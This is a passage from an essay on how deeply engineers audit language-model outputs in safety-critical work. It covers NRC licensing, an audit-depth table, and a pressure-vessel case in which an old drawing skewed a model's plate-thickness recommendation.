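The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, also uses AI. Its current tools include Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency was still exploring uses in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. It trains staff to recognise when AI is appropriate, to validate and challenge its output, and to know when human judgement must prevail.

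In June 2026 the agency's chief data officer said that AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from AI, because reviews would probably have become shorter without it. A 2025 executive order directed the agency to set fixed deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for extending the operation of existing ones (POWER, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026).

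A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory would go further, by having AI agents handle routine exchanges between applicant and regulator. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) studied more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions between the two sides were routine, in that they involved no blocking issue. He estimates that an application would cost $28 million and take 15 months with the agents, compared with about $500 million and seven years for an earlier application by NuScale. He also estimates a time saving of 65%, which must be based on a different comparison, because going from seven years to 15 months would save 82%.

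Someone still has to recognise the other 5% in time. A confused answer to a routine question may also show a reviewer that the applicant doesn't understand the plant. If agents handle both sides of the exchange, the regulator loses that signal.

If applicants and regulators both use AI, the quality of the human review becomes more important, but experienced reviewers are leaving. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior people. The rule lets applicants reuse data from government reactor projects, but the agency says it will still review every application independently.

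The Gordian test may also not have been independent. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC as a collaborator, although the energy department's announcement does not. If the NRC helped develop a drafting tool, it would be sensible for people outside that project to review applications written with it.

### How deep the audit should go

An office can't give every output the same scrutiny. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how autonomously the model acts, how great the impact is, and how observable the results are. The paper warns against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason.

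The table below gives one way to set the depth of an audit, based on how serious an error would be and how easily the output can be checked.

| Consequence of an error | Engineers can recalculate or look up everything | Engineers can check only part of it | The output is mainly a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor rework | Check a random sample. | Check the main values and their sources. | Have the responsible engineer read it. |
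| Costly damage or delay | Recalculate every result that someone will use. | Check every claim that has a source, and test the rest with changed inputs. | Have an engineer record a judgement before reading the model's. |
| Injury or death | Recalculate independently and search for missing loads and hazards. | Do the same for the checkable part, and have a second team analyse the rest from scratch. | Have people complete the analysis first, and use the model only to suggest additions. |

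If the model acts on its own output, for example by sending a plate order to a supplier, the office should use the next row down. The table also assumes that people check each output as it arrives. If the office wants to check fewer outputs because the model has done well before, it needs to run the tests with changed inputs even where everything is easy to recalculate.

### The decision on the vessel

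A ruptured vessel can kill people, and an engineer can recalculate the shell in a few minutes. The table therefore calls for an independent recalculation and a search for missing loads. The auditor has done the recalculation, but the search has left one load unresolved. The decision is as follows:

1. Reject the 8 mm plate, which is too thin with spot radiography.
2. Correct the joint efficiency to 0.85, with a reference to UW-12, which raises the required thickness to 8.61 mm.
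3. Do not approve a replacement until an engineer has confirmed the type of joint, the corrosion allowance, the plate tolerance and the effect of repeated loading.
4. Review every other output that the model produced with an old drawing attached.

The third item could rule out the 10 mm plate that seemed adequate earlier. A corrosion allowance of 1.5 mm would raise the required thickness for a vessel full of water from 8.83 mm to 10.33 mm, so the engineer would have to choose 12 mm plate. Fifty fillings a day add up to 365,000 over 20 years, and this repeated loading needs its own calculation, usually under the fatigue rules in Division 2 of the code.

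The office should review other outputs because the drawing test showed that an old drawing can change the recommendation. It can find the affected calculations in its record, which lists the files attached to each run. It should recalculate all of them from their current specifications, since recalculating only a sample would leave the known fault in the rest.

The office checks vessels already in service first, then those in fabrication, then those not yet being built. Within each group, it can start with the calculations that recommend the same thickness as the old drawing. A match doesn't prove an error, because the old thickness may also be right for the new vessel, and calculations that recommend a different thickness can still be wrong. If the plate on a vessel in service turns out to be too thin, the office has to tell the owner at once. The owner may need to lower the pressure or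 take the vessel out of use.

The office can keep using the model. It can blank out the thickness on old drawings, require a UW-12 reference for every joint efficiency, and have a named engineer recalculate each shell before signing.
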